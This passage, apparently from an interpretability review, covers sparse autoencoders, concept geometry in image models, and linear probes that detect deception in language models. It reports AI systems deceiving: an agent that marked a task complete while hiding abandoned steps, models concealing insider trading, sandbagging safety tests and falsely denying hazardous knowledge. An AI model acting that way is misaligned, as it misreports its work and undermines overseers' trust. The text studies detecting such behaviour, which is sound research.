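The score depends heavily on how the set of features is chosen. For a Matryoshka SAE with 256 features, the sets of up to ten that the method built for COCO labels scored 0.34 above an untrained control, while sets of the ten best individual features scored 0.08. With 2,048 features, the figures were 0.40 and 0.16. Sparse probing also ranks features individually, but this should matter less because its classifier can give a redundant or misleading feature a small weight.

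The control is an untrained autoencoder with random weights, needed because a larger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance. The control's score does rise with its size, but trained SAEs score clearly higher. Some other measures did not favour trained SAEs. When the researchers replaced the trained SAE with the untrained one, a common score for whether features have a single meaning hardly changed, and a measure of how well an SAE preserves similarities between images rose.

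Klotz and colleagues also tested the matches on edited images. They used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes with and without one kind of object. The "spotted" features should turn on when spots appear, and the "solid" features should turn off. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test.

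In the same test, larger dictionaries in TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for the bird images matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some matches in the larger dictionaries probably relied on things that often appear alongside the labelled concept in photographs. For "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated one matched feature all showed tennis, but at least one had no visible ball.

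On the bird images, every SAE scored well below a linear probe on the original activations. The researchers conclude that individual features recover only part of the information about attributes. The probe has an advantage because it can weight every number in the activation, whereas the match combines at most three features and ignores how strongly they are active. Ignoring strength may not be the main handicap, though, because the matches for birds got worse when the researchers used strengths to choose the features.

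### Dictionaries that people specify

Rocchi and colleagues compare learned dictionaries with the ones inside concept bottleneck models. These models must score a list of human concepts, such as "yellow beak", before naming a bird's species. Each concept has its own direction, so the list amounts to a dictionary that people specified and the model learned to apply.

Both kinds of dictionary use only strengths of zero or more, so the sums they can form make up a cone, the set of all non-negative weighted sums of their directions. In a plane, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the quarter where neither coordinate is negative. The vector (0.6, 0.8) lies inside this cone, so a dictionary with those two directions can rebuild it. For (1, −0.5), which lies outside, the closest sum is (1, 0), which accounts for 80 per cent of the vector's squared length.

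If an SAE had found the human concepts, its cone should contain their directions, and each should need only a few features. The first section gave two of Rocchi and colleagues' measures for ResNet-50: coverage of the concept directions, and how well the SAE's features together predict the concept scores. For a third measure, they linked each feature to the concept whose scores it follows most closely. They then checked whether the 20 most active features on an image pointed to its 20 highest-scoring concepts. The table gives the results for a trained SAE, with those for a random one in brackets:

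| Image model and dataset | Coverage of directions | Variance in concept scores explained | Top-20 agreement (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 1% (91%) | 76% (20%) | 0.17 (0.05) |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 1% (87%) | 77% (27%) | 0.15 (0.05) |
| ViT, CUB | 20% (75%) | 81% (71%) | 0.13 (0.07) |
| DINOv2, CUB | 14% (74%) | 86% (77%) | 0.12 (0.09) |

As with ResNet-50, the random dictionary has better coverage, probably because its vectors point in all directions. The three vectors 120 degrees apart in the superposition example generate the whole plane, whereas three vectors within a narrow fan generate only that fan. Training is likely to concentrate a dictionary's directions where the activations lie.

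The other two measures also favour the trained SAE, but one suggests that it captures the concepts much better than the other does. On ImageNet, all the features together predict most of the variation in the concept scores, but agreement is poor when each feature is matched to a single concept. On CUB, even a random SAE predicts most of the variation, so the high figures there are weak evidence that the SAE learned the concepts through training.

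### Why a few features fall short

A linear probe on the activation could score higher than a probe on a few SAE features because the SAE has lost information, because the concept is spread over more features than the second probe may use, or because the labels don't match any category in the model. A third probe on all the features would help separate the first two explanations. If the activation probe scores 0.95, the all-feature probe 0.93 and a 16-feature probe 0.85, then lost information accounts for 0.02 of the gap and spread across features for 0.08. But Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 512 features, and Klotz and colleagues at most 20.

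SAEs lose information, and the usual score, the share of variance explained, can understate how much. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large values can put nearly all the variance in a language model's activations along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the other directions together account for about 0.11 per cent of the variance. Their SAE failed to explain 33 per cent of that remainder, but it still scored 99.96 per cent because the unexplained part was only 0.04 per cent of the total. Across the models they tested, SAEs left between 12 and 33 per cent of the remainder unexplained.

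However, this loss doesn't seem to limit the accuracy of small probes. Delisle and Tan improved the reconstruction by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. The error in the remainder fell by a third in Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. But the average accuracy of 20-feature probes across four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

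Rocchi and colleagues' results suggest that the loss may matter more when a probe can use all the features. They compute each concept score directly from the activation, as a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, so wrong labels can't explain why the features miss about a quarter of the variation on ImageNet. The squeezing might account for some of this, and lost information for the rest.

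The steady improvement up to 512 features and the better results from small sets than from single features both suggest that many concepts are spread across multiple features. The English-only "living room" feature also suggests this, since detecting the concept in several languages would presumably require more features. Splitting, absorption and tiling could each produce this pattern.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that going from 16,000 features to 1 million made almost no difference to how well small probes performed, though the trend was very slightly downward. If features simply split as the dictionary grew, we would expect small probes to do worse, because each piece of the concept would be smaller. SAEs that allow more features to be active on each token produced better probes. This could be because broad features stay active more often, or just because less information is lost.

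More consistent dictionaries don't seem to concentrate concepts into fewer features either. ConSDL, the method from Choi and colleagues, only roughly matched the best SAEs in tests that included these 113 tasks, with one or five features per probe. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that sets of active features are a meaningful unit of analysis, which would make it misguided to search for the one right feature.

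Errors in the labels may explain some of the shortfall. One of the 113 tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A single feature that seems to respond to ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on this task, but many of its apparent mistakes looked like labelling errors. For instance, it was active on "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels grammatical.

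Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the single feature matched the majority vote more often than a probe on 128 features did, and that probe matched it more often than a linear probe on the activation. The more flexible probes had apparently learned the labels' errors along with the concept.

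But the majority isn't always right. The feature also activated on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical. The model's category may be closer to "sounds odd" than to "ungrammatical", in which case even flawless grammaticality labels wouldn't match it perfectly. Klotz and colleagues found a similar mismatch in features for "orange upperparts" in birds, which also picked out birds that were orange underneath. The features seemed to represent the colour without its location.

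Labels can also make a concept look simpler than it is. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, one feature identified three different categories of news story, each with an AUROC of about 0.99. It responded to text length, which happened to differ between the positive and negative examples. Testing the probe on stories of equal length would have exposed the problem, but adding more features would not, since the score was already almost perfect.

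## What image models show about the shape of a concept

It is easier to test the shape of a concept with images than with text, because an experimenter can change one property of a picture by a known amount but can't do the same with, for example, how deceptive a sentence is. A program can draw the same curve at every angle, or move a light around a 3D model, without changing anything else. If the activations follow a smooth path, the experimenter can compare each point on it with the true angle or brightness.

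Researchers have found several such paths in InceptionV1, the early image model from the debate over polysemantic neurons. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) reports that a manual search of one layer found a path along which the number of pieces of fruit changes, another for the number of people and a third for how blurred the foliage is. The best-studied example is the angle of a curve.

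### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers. Each responds most to curves that face a particular direction, and its response weakens gradually as the curve turns away from that direction. Together, the ten cover most directions. The network learned these detectors even though it was trained only to name the objects in photographs.

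The curves in photographs aren't labelled by angle, so the researchers drew curves at known angles. Some drawings made a neuron fire up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness had little effect on the response, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift it by several standard deviations. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers built neurons by hand that respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do. Few concepts in any network are this well understood, so curves are a good test for newer methods.

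The ten neurons leave some gaps between the angles they cover. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and found features that match the known neurons and others that fill several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into a feature for each angle and a third feature that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, so the third may have been an artifact of the autoencoder. Gorton calls the work a very early report and did not systematically test how common these cases are.

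Each SAE feature still covers only a narrow band of angles, the tiling described in the section on curved surfaces. Michaud and colleagues produced the same effect with an artificial circle, where an SAE could use dozens of features before its training loss stopped improving.

Fel and colleagues then trained a block-sparse featurizer, which replaces single directions with small groups of them. One block of 16 directions was active on curves at every angle and rebuilt the whole loop. To find out how the block represents an angle θ, they split the loop into periodic components. The first repeats once per full turn, like (cos θ, sin θ), so it has a different value for every angle. The second repeats twice, like (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), so it is the same for curves that face opposite ways. The third repeats every 120 degrees. The table gives the percentage of variance that each component carries:

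| | Once per turn | Twice | Three times | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Reconstruction by the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The researchers needed the control because periodic components can describe any closed loop, including a noisy circle. They kept the first component of the network's response, replaced the rest with equally strong noise and passed the result through the same block. The second and third components almost vanished, so they aren't an effect of noise or of the block itself.

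The periodic components could still come from the neurons. Suppose evenly spaced neurons each respond to angles in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. As the angle changes, their joint activity traces a closed loop, and the first four periodic components carry about 64, 28, 7 and 1 per cent of the variance. A ring of separate detectors and a single loop with several periodic components can therefore be two descriptions of the same activations.

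Fel and colleagues regard the many SAE features as an artefact of the method. That is plausible, because the number of features depends on the dictionary. But the neurons, which are part of the network, also divide up the circle, and the next layer receives each neuron's output separately. So "curve at this angle" is a real unit in InceptionV1, even though the loop better describes how these units are related.

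### How a block-sparse featurizer works

The formula resembles that of an SAE:

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g

Here D_g is a block of b directions, and z_g is a vector of b coordinates instead of a single strength. The length of z_g determines whether the block counts as active. In two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues tested, the featurizer keeps the k longest vectors and sets the others to zero. For example, if three blocks have coordinates (0, 1), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0), their lengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and with k = 2 the featurizer sets the third to zero.

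The position inside an active block encodes which version of the concept is present. In a two-dimensional block for curves, (1, 0) might be a curve facing right and (0, 1) one facing up. A curve facing left would be (−1, 0), so the coordinates must be able to be negative, unlike the strengths in an ordinary SAE. No single coordinate has meaning on its own, because rotating the axes inside a block changes the coordinates without changing the sum or any length.

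This design follows from treating an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds, the additive mixture described earlier. Fel and colleagues show that if each block is either off or equally likely to be anywhere within a ball, the most probable coordinates minimise the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. The penalty doesn't depend on the position within the block. An ordinary SAE has a penalty for every direction it uses, which favours tiling.

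They first tested the method on artificial activations made from 128 known concepts in 128 dimensions. Half of the concepts were line segments, and the rest were curved or extended shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation combined four concepts. The shapes would need nearly 240 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so the space was more crowded than in the artificial test by Bhalla and colleagues.

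The score was R², the share of a concept's variance that its best-matching block could rebuild. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a method that knew the true subspaces scored 0.99. A standard SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use one feature for each of a concept's dimensions. However, the data were built to fit the assumption behind the blocks, so a real network could give a different result.

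### Counting bits and dimensions

For real activations, Fel and colleagues used DINOv3, which succeeds DINOv2 and was also trained without labels. Reconstruction improves whenever a dictionary gets more freedom, so they compared description lengths, which measure how compactly a dictionary can encode activations. Each activation's description contains a list of the active units, their coordinates and a correction for whatever the sum leaves out. The total length also includes the dictionary itself, counted once. The best dictionary needs the fewest bits in total at a given accuracy.

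Blocks save bits mainly in the list of active units. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same total number of directions would need about 664 bits to specify 64 active directions out of 32,768. The saving is lost if most blocks need only one of their four coordinates.

The researchers chose the accuracy by rounding DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measuring how well simple classifiers still worked. Recognising objects and dividing a picture into regions were almost unaffected until about 20 per cent of the variance was lost, but depth estimates worsened once the loss passed about 10 per cent.

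At the 20 per cent level, blocks whose directions are at right angles needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best. In a version without the right angles, the best size was between one and three, so single directions sometimes did best. Fel and colleagues say that the differences near the best size are small, and that only the general preference for modest blocks is reliable.

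They also measured how many dimensions each block uses. By their main measure, stable rank, the average block used two to four dimensions, even when it had 16 available. But stable rank gives little weight to dimensions in which a block varies weakly. The curve block needs six dimensions for its first three components, yet its stable rank must be below four because the first component carries so much of the variance. Another measure in the same study, which gives more weight to weak dimensions, suggests that two of the three versions used about ten of the 16. The range of two to four therefore better describes the number of strong dimensions in a typical concept than its full size.

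### Light, shadow and pretzels

Next, Fel and colleagues looked for a concept they could check against a physical quantity. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around and above them, then searched DINOv3's blocks for ones that changed with the light. One block varied with the amount of sunlight on the object and another with the amount of cast shadow. Both were active on all twelve objects, so they seem to represent lighting rather than the shape of any one object.

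This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence that lighting needs a block. The block's length followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, but a single direction can also represent brightness by its strength. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting into many features for different regions and intensities, but the experiment didn't compare the blocks with an SAE. The researchers also chose the two blocks for following the light on these same models.

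For each kind of object in ImageNet, the best single block had a higher F1 than the best single SAE feature at detecting it. But the comparison favours blocks, because the researchers used the labels to find the best direction inside each block, whereas an SAE feature has only one direction. A fairer comparison would use a small set of SAE features with fitted weights, like those in the previous section.

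The researchers tested whether blocks affect a model's output using SDXL, which generates images from text. They asked for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at different positions. Different positions gave different kinds of pretzel, and nearby positions usually gave similar ones. They saw the same pattern for hats, men and coffee. The position inside a block therefore influences the output, but the researchers report only example images and don't measure whether steering inside a block gives better pictures than steering along a single direction.

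### Concepts as regions around typical examples

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a different shape for the concepts in DINOv2. They began with an SAE of 32,000 features and found several patterns that are hard to explain if features are nearly independent directions. Some pairs of features stood for opposites, such as white and black shirts, and pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Features useful for the same task, such as judging depth, pointed in more similar directions than random features did. Within a single image, the patches' activations formed a connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position.

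One proposal is that a concept is a region around typical examples, called archetypes. A patch of rabbit fur might be mostly "rabbit" among the animals, mostly "brown" among the colours and mostly "fluffy" among the textures. Each group contributes a weighted mixture of its archetypes, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, and these mixtures are added together.

For example, let the animal archetypes be rabbit (4, 0), cat (0, 4) and horse (0, 0). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat is at (3, 1). On the linear account, doubling this to (6, 2) gives a more intense version of the same thing. On the archetype account, (6, 2) doesn't represent any mixture of these animals because it is outside the triangle formed by the three archetypes.

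Peter Gärdenfors proposed a similar idea earlier, describing concepts as convex regions in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two shades both count as brown, every shade on the line between them should too. Prototypes are the points that best represent a region.

Attention provides a possible mechanism. An attention head outputs a convex mixture of the vectors for the tokens or patches it attends to, meaning a weighted average whose weights are zero or more and add up to 1. For example, mixing the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives (1, 1), which lies inside the triangle they form. A layer passes the output of each of its heads through a matrix and adds the results, which gives a sum of convex mixtures.

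This argument doesn't show that the corners of these triangles are concepts. The vectors a head averages come from the current image, so they vary between images. The attention output is also added to the existing activation, and later layers of neurons change the sum further. The same mathematics applies to every model that uses this kind of attention, whatever concepts it has learned.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* reports three signals from DINOv2 itself, which it describes as "compatible evidence, not proof". The first is that straight lines between the activations of two patches quickly moved away from real activations, while paths that hopped between neighbouring activations stayed close. The hopping paths had to stay close, because they pass through real activations. The straight-line result is harder to reconcile with the account than it first appears, because a sum of convex shapes is itself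 convex and should contain every straight line between its points. The result could still fit if different patches use different groups of archetypes, as the account allows, or if real activations fill the shape unevenly. Curved surfaces would explain it more directly.

For the second signal, the researchers rebuilt each image's patches as mixtures of a few archetypes. Ten archetypes gave a lower error than the SAE, even though a mixture is more restricted than an ordinary sum. But they fitted new archetypes to each image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, because their weights add up to 1, so the result may mostly reflect how few dimensions a single image needs. The third signal is that archetypes tended to be active in clusters, as expected if they belonged to groups, though other kinds of structure could also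 produce such clusters.

Even if the account is right, one layer's activations may not be enough to identify the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments and also of a triangle and the same triangle upside down, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which pieces made it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* therefore recommends also using attention weights and earlier layers.

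A more direct test would average the activations of two rabbit patches and check whether later layers still respond to the result as a rabbit. If the concept is a convex region, they should. This might fail for other concepts, such as curves. Averaging the curve detectors' activations for two curves that face opposite ways cancels the first and third periodic components, leaving only about a third of the variance. If later layers no longer respond to that average as a curve, the concept "curve" isn't a convex region in that layer. Convex regions could still describe some concepts, such as kinds of animal, while loops describe others.

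### When the dictionary ignores neighbouring patches

An SAE can also break up a visual concept for a reason unrelated to curvature. Objects usually cover several neighbouring patches of an image, but an ordinary SAE processes each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling the patches wouldn't change the SAE's training loss. In effect, the SAE treats the features in each patch as independent of those in neighbouring patches.

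Suppose grass covers four patches in a row. One feature could have strengths 1, 1, 1, 1, or two features could alternate, with strengths 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The total strength is 4 either way, so if both options rebuild the patches equally well, SAE training doesn't favour the single feature. A penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring patches would be 0 for the single feature and 6 for the alternating pair.

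Mencattini and colleagues add such a penalty in a method called Spatial-SAE. It predicts part of each patch's features from the patches around it and uses a second set of features for local details such as edges. They tested it on artificial images with known concepts, using four types of SAE and 300 settings for each. On average, it recovered the concepts better in 96 per cent of comparisons. It also did better than the same two-part design without the penalty, so the improvement doesn't come only from having two sets of features.

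One test on DINOv2 measured how well the best single feature for each kind of region matched labels drawn by people, as a percentage of a linear probe's score. Adding the penalty raised this figure from 57.5 to 65.4 for a TopK SAE, and the other three types improved as well. Reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine detail. Some of the gain may come from the labels, because people mark objects as continuous regions and the penalty favours continuous features. But a language model that wasn't told which method produced each feature also rated the new ones as more consistent across images.

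Spatial-SAE still gives each feature a single direction, so part of the fragmentation in earlier dictionaries came from ignoring neighbouring patches rather than from forcing curved concepts into straight directions. Finding several features for one visual concept is therefore weak evidence about the concept's shape unless the method accounts for both problems. Even with Spatial-SAE, the best single feature performs much worse than a linear probe.

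### From angles and light to abstract concepts

Some of these results probably carry over to language models. Bhalla and colleagues compare the features that tile Llama's manifolds to the tuning curves of neurons in the brain, each of which responds most to a preferred value. Curve detectors are similar. But the language examples also have natural scales, such as temperature or the calendar.

These exact shapes may not carry over to other kinds of models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong units for language or video, where concepts can be hierarchical or change over time. They also suggest that DINOv3's concepts may be roughly three-dimensional because of the visual and spatial tasks it is used for. DINOv2 is a special case for convex regions because its training compares images with a large set of learned prototypes, which encourages activations that are mixtures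 of typical examples. A model trained only to predict the next word has no such prototypes.

Abstract concepts also lack an independent measurement. With curves and sunlight, researchers know the right order of the examples before they look at any activations. To order examples of dishonesty, they would have to decide whether a white lie falls between an honest answer and a fraud, and whether the scale should measure the speaker's intention, the harm done or how false the statement is. Each choice would put the examples in a different order. A smooth path through the activations could then reflect the chosen scale, or something that changes with it, such as the topic or the length of the text.

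The problem of neighbouring patches has a closer parallel in text. Mencattini and colleagues cite an argument that SAEs for language models should not treat tokens as independent either. A misleading explanation can extend over many tokens, much as grass extends over many patches, so a dictionary that used the surrounding tokens might represent it with fewer features. The same penalty would work less well for individual words, since neighbouring words often mean different things.

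## Whether deception has one representation

Deception is harder to measure than the angle of a curve because it combines several properties, and a probe that appears to detect it may detect only one of them. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, starts from the traditional definition, in which a deceiver deliberately leads someone to believe something that is false and that the deceiver thinks is false. Language models may not have beliefs or intentions in this sense, so Berger also gives a looser definition, in which deception is behaviour that causes false beliefs and occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

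### What lies, omissions, role-play and flattery share

A textbook case of deception has three parts. The speaker makes a false or misleading statement, believes the contrary and aims to mislead the listener. Many related cases have only some of these parts:

| Case | Statement | Contrary belief? | Aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | False | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth or omission | True but misleading | Yes | Yes |
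| Playing a liar in a user's story | False | Yes | No, the user knows it is fiction |
| Agreeing with a user to please them | Often false | Perhaps | Perhaps not |
| Honest mistake | False | No | No |

Berger's example of a misleading truth comes from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had personal Swiss accounts. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour in an AI agent, which added songs to a playlist as requested but gave up on removing others after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and reported the additions without mentioning the abandoned removals.

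A probe that has learned to separate true statements from false ones should have trouble with such cases. Berger trained truth probes on about 6,200 statements for three small models, then tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. In one version the model read only the statements, and in the other it read each one as the answer to a question. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer as false:

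| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Question and answer | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and answer | 80% | 64% | 5% |

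The first format is an unfair test because a remark about a company's bank account is misleading only as an answer to a question about personal accounts. The probes' improvement in the second format is encouraging, but they may have been responding to irrelevance rather than deception. For example, one misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat was a remark about what African predators hunt.

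Berger suggests also probing for the model's representation of what the listener believes. Deception would then be a mismatch between that reading and a reading of what the model represents as true. The locked-door example in the first section showed that no weighted sum of two such features can detect a mismatch. Either the model has a further feature for the mismatch itself, or a monitor has to compare the two readings in a separate, non-linear step.

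### A probe for the instruction to deceive

The best-known deception probe targets the aim behind a statement rather than the statement itself. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) introduced it, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes how it works. The researchers write the same simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, into the model's side of a conversation twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model was given.

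The response has the same words in both cases, so the probe can't rely on them. The probe also ignores the last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet produced "largest" or "smallest", so there is no true or false claim to detect.

The probe also worked in more realistic cases, with an AUROC above 0.96 for detecting when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety test (sandbagging). However, it fired on harmless fiction and role-play too, so it may partly detect the difference between reporting facts and making things up.

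Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe with the same two instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and it scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, when tested on questions to which the model knew the answer. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about what the company knew of software faults, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

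### When lies score lower than honest answers

A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found more extreme cases. They trained probes on a mixture of honest and deceptive responses that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told for different reasons. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, about two-thirds of the way through the network:

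| What the model lies about | Ordinary probe | Probe after a follow-up question | Same, but trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, when told to keep it secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

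In the last row, a random lie outranked a random honest answer only 13 per cent of the time. A direction unrelated to the lies would usually score near 0.5. It could score well below that by chance, but all five types of ordinary probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on these lies, and Moustafa and colleagues note that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 in the original benchmark. So these probes do respond to something that separates the lies from the honest answers, but they usually score the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing the sign would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but nobody could know to do this without labelled examples.

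Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the inverse of an ordinary fabrication. But a confound such as tone could produce the same score. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for deceit and one for a cautious tone. In the training data, honest answers are at (0, 1) and lies, which tend to sound confident, are at (1, 0). A probe that points from the honest answers to the lies has weights (1, −1). In the new test, the honest answer is an admission of dangerous knowledge, at (0, 0), and the lie sounds like a polite refusal, at (1, 2). The probe gives the honest answer 0 and the lie −1, even though the deceit coordinate is 1 for both kinds of lie.

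A probe trained on the new test would have weights (1, 2) and would fail on the old data, where it scores honest answers 2 and lies 1. But a probe with weights (1, 0) works on both datasets, so the failure of each trained probe on the other's data doesn't rule out a shared representation. Moustafa and colleagues accept that differences between their training data and the tests probably contributed to the low scores.

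The 0.95 in the table isn't exactly comparable to the 0.13, because the probe that scored 0.95 reads the model's activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. But a probe trained on the general mixture scored only 0.12 on these lies when it read the same follow-up question. The training examples, rather than the follow-up question, therefore seem to account for most of the difference.

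Another confound is that a truth probe may detect which answer the model is about to give, rather than whether the statement is true. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Gemma models label factual statements true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and linear probes could predict the model's answer in all three conditions. If a probe's training data contain only honest answers, the model's answer always matches the truth, so the probe may learn to predict the answer. Its scores then reverse when the model has to lie.

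### General and specific truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of transfer. They argue that a model can have one truth direction that works across many domains and others that work in only some or just one. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics.

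They also built two unusual tests. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B answered a science question and was then given it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the researchers counted it as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so they counted a true statement as the lie because it violated what the user expected. Both labels are debatable. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its mind, and few people would call a true statement a lie just because its speaker had promised to lie.

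Probes trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, and on some existing tests of strategic deception. They almost completely failed on both unusual tests, with AUROCs around 0.55. A probe trained on the second unusual test scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

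Ying and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which probes would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂, explained 56 per cent of the variation in AUROC. A version called Mahalanobis cosine similarity explained 98 per cent:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no covariance between them, the new measure is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or about 0.92. The weights differ only on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so the probes rank most examples in nearly the same order. The new measure also avoids the problem with angles described earlier, because stretching the activations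 and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change it.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain separates lies from honest answers almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores closely match its scores should too. Because calculating the measure requires training a probe on the test domain, researchers can use it to explain a failure of transfer after the fact, but not to predict one for a kind of lie they have no examples of.

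To find both general and narrower directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations and trained another on what was left. The first direction was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked on every domain. After removing these and some that worked for groups of domains, the researchers trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others.

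A second method erased everything a linear probe could use to read one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own domains, but they now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that different types of truth have overlapping sets of directions. However, Ying and colleagues had a language model write most of the statements and warn that it may have introduced misleading patterns, so some directions that seem specific to one domain could reflect how the model phrased the statements in it.

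Steering is one way to check for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers altered activations along each direction and measured the ratio of the probability the model assigned to a correct answer to the probability it assigned to an incorrect one. Most of the specific directions raised the log of that ratio slightly, by an average of 0.05, or about 5 per cent in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The test consisted of factual questions, whereas the general direction also mixed in sycophancy, and the specific direction for sycophancy lowered the log ratio even more. As noted earlier, a probe's weights may not make a good steering vector, so the general direction may still be a good detector.

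Training also changes how these kinds of truth are related. Language models first learn to predict text, and post-training then turns them into assistants. Before post-training, probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. After post-training, they scored 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. What deception shares with other falsehoods may therefore depend on how a developer trained the model as well as on what deception is.

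### Shared direction or sum of separate ones?

The success of joint training has two possible explanations. One is that all lies share a direction, as in the example with deceit and caution, where every lie moved the activation along the same coordinate and joint training could isolate it. The other is that the probe combines unrelated directions. For example, if three kinds of lie move activations along (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), they have nothing in common, but a probe with weights (1, 1, 1, 0) detects all three equally well. The probe's direction is the sum of the three specific ones, as in claim (b), and it gives a score of zero to a fourth kind of lie along (0, 0, 0, 1).

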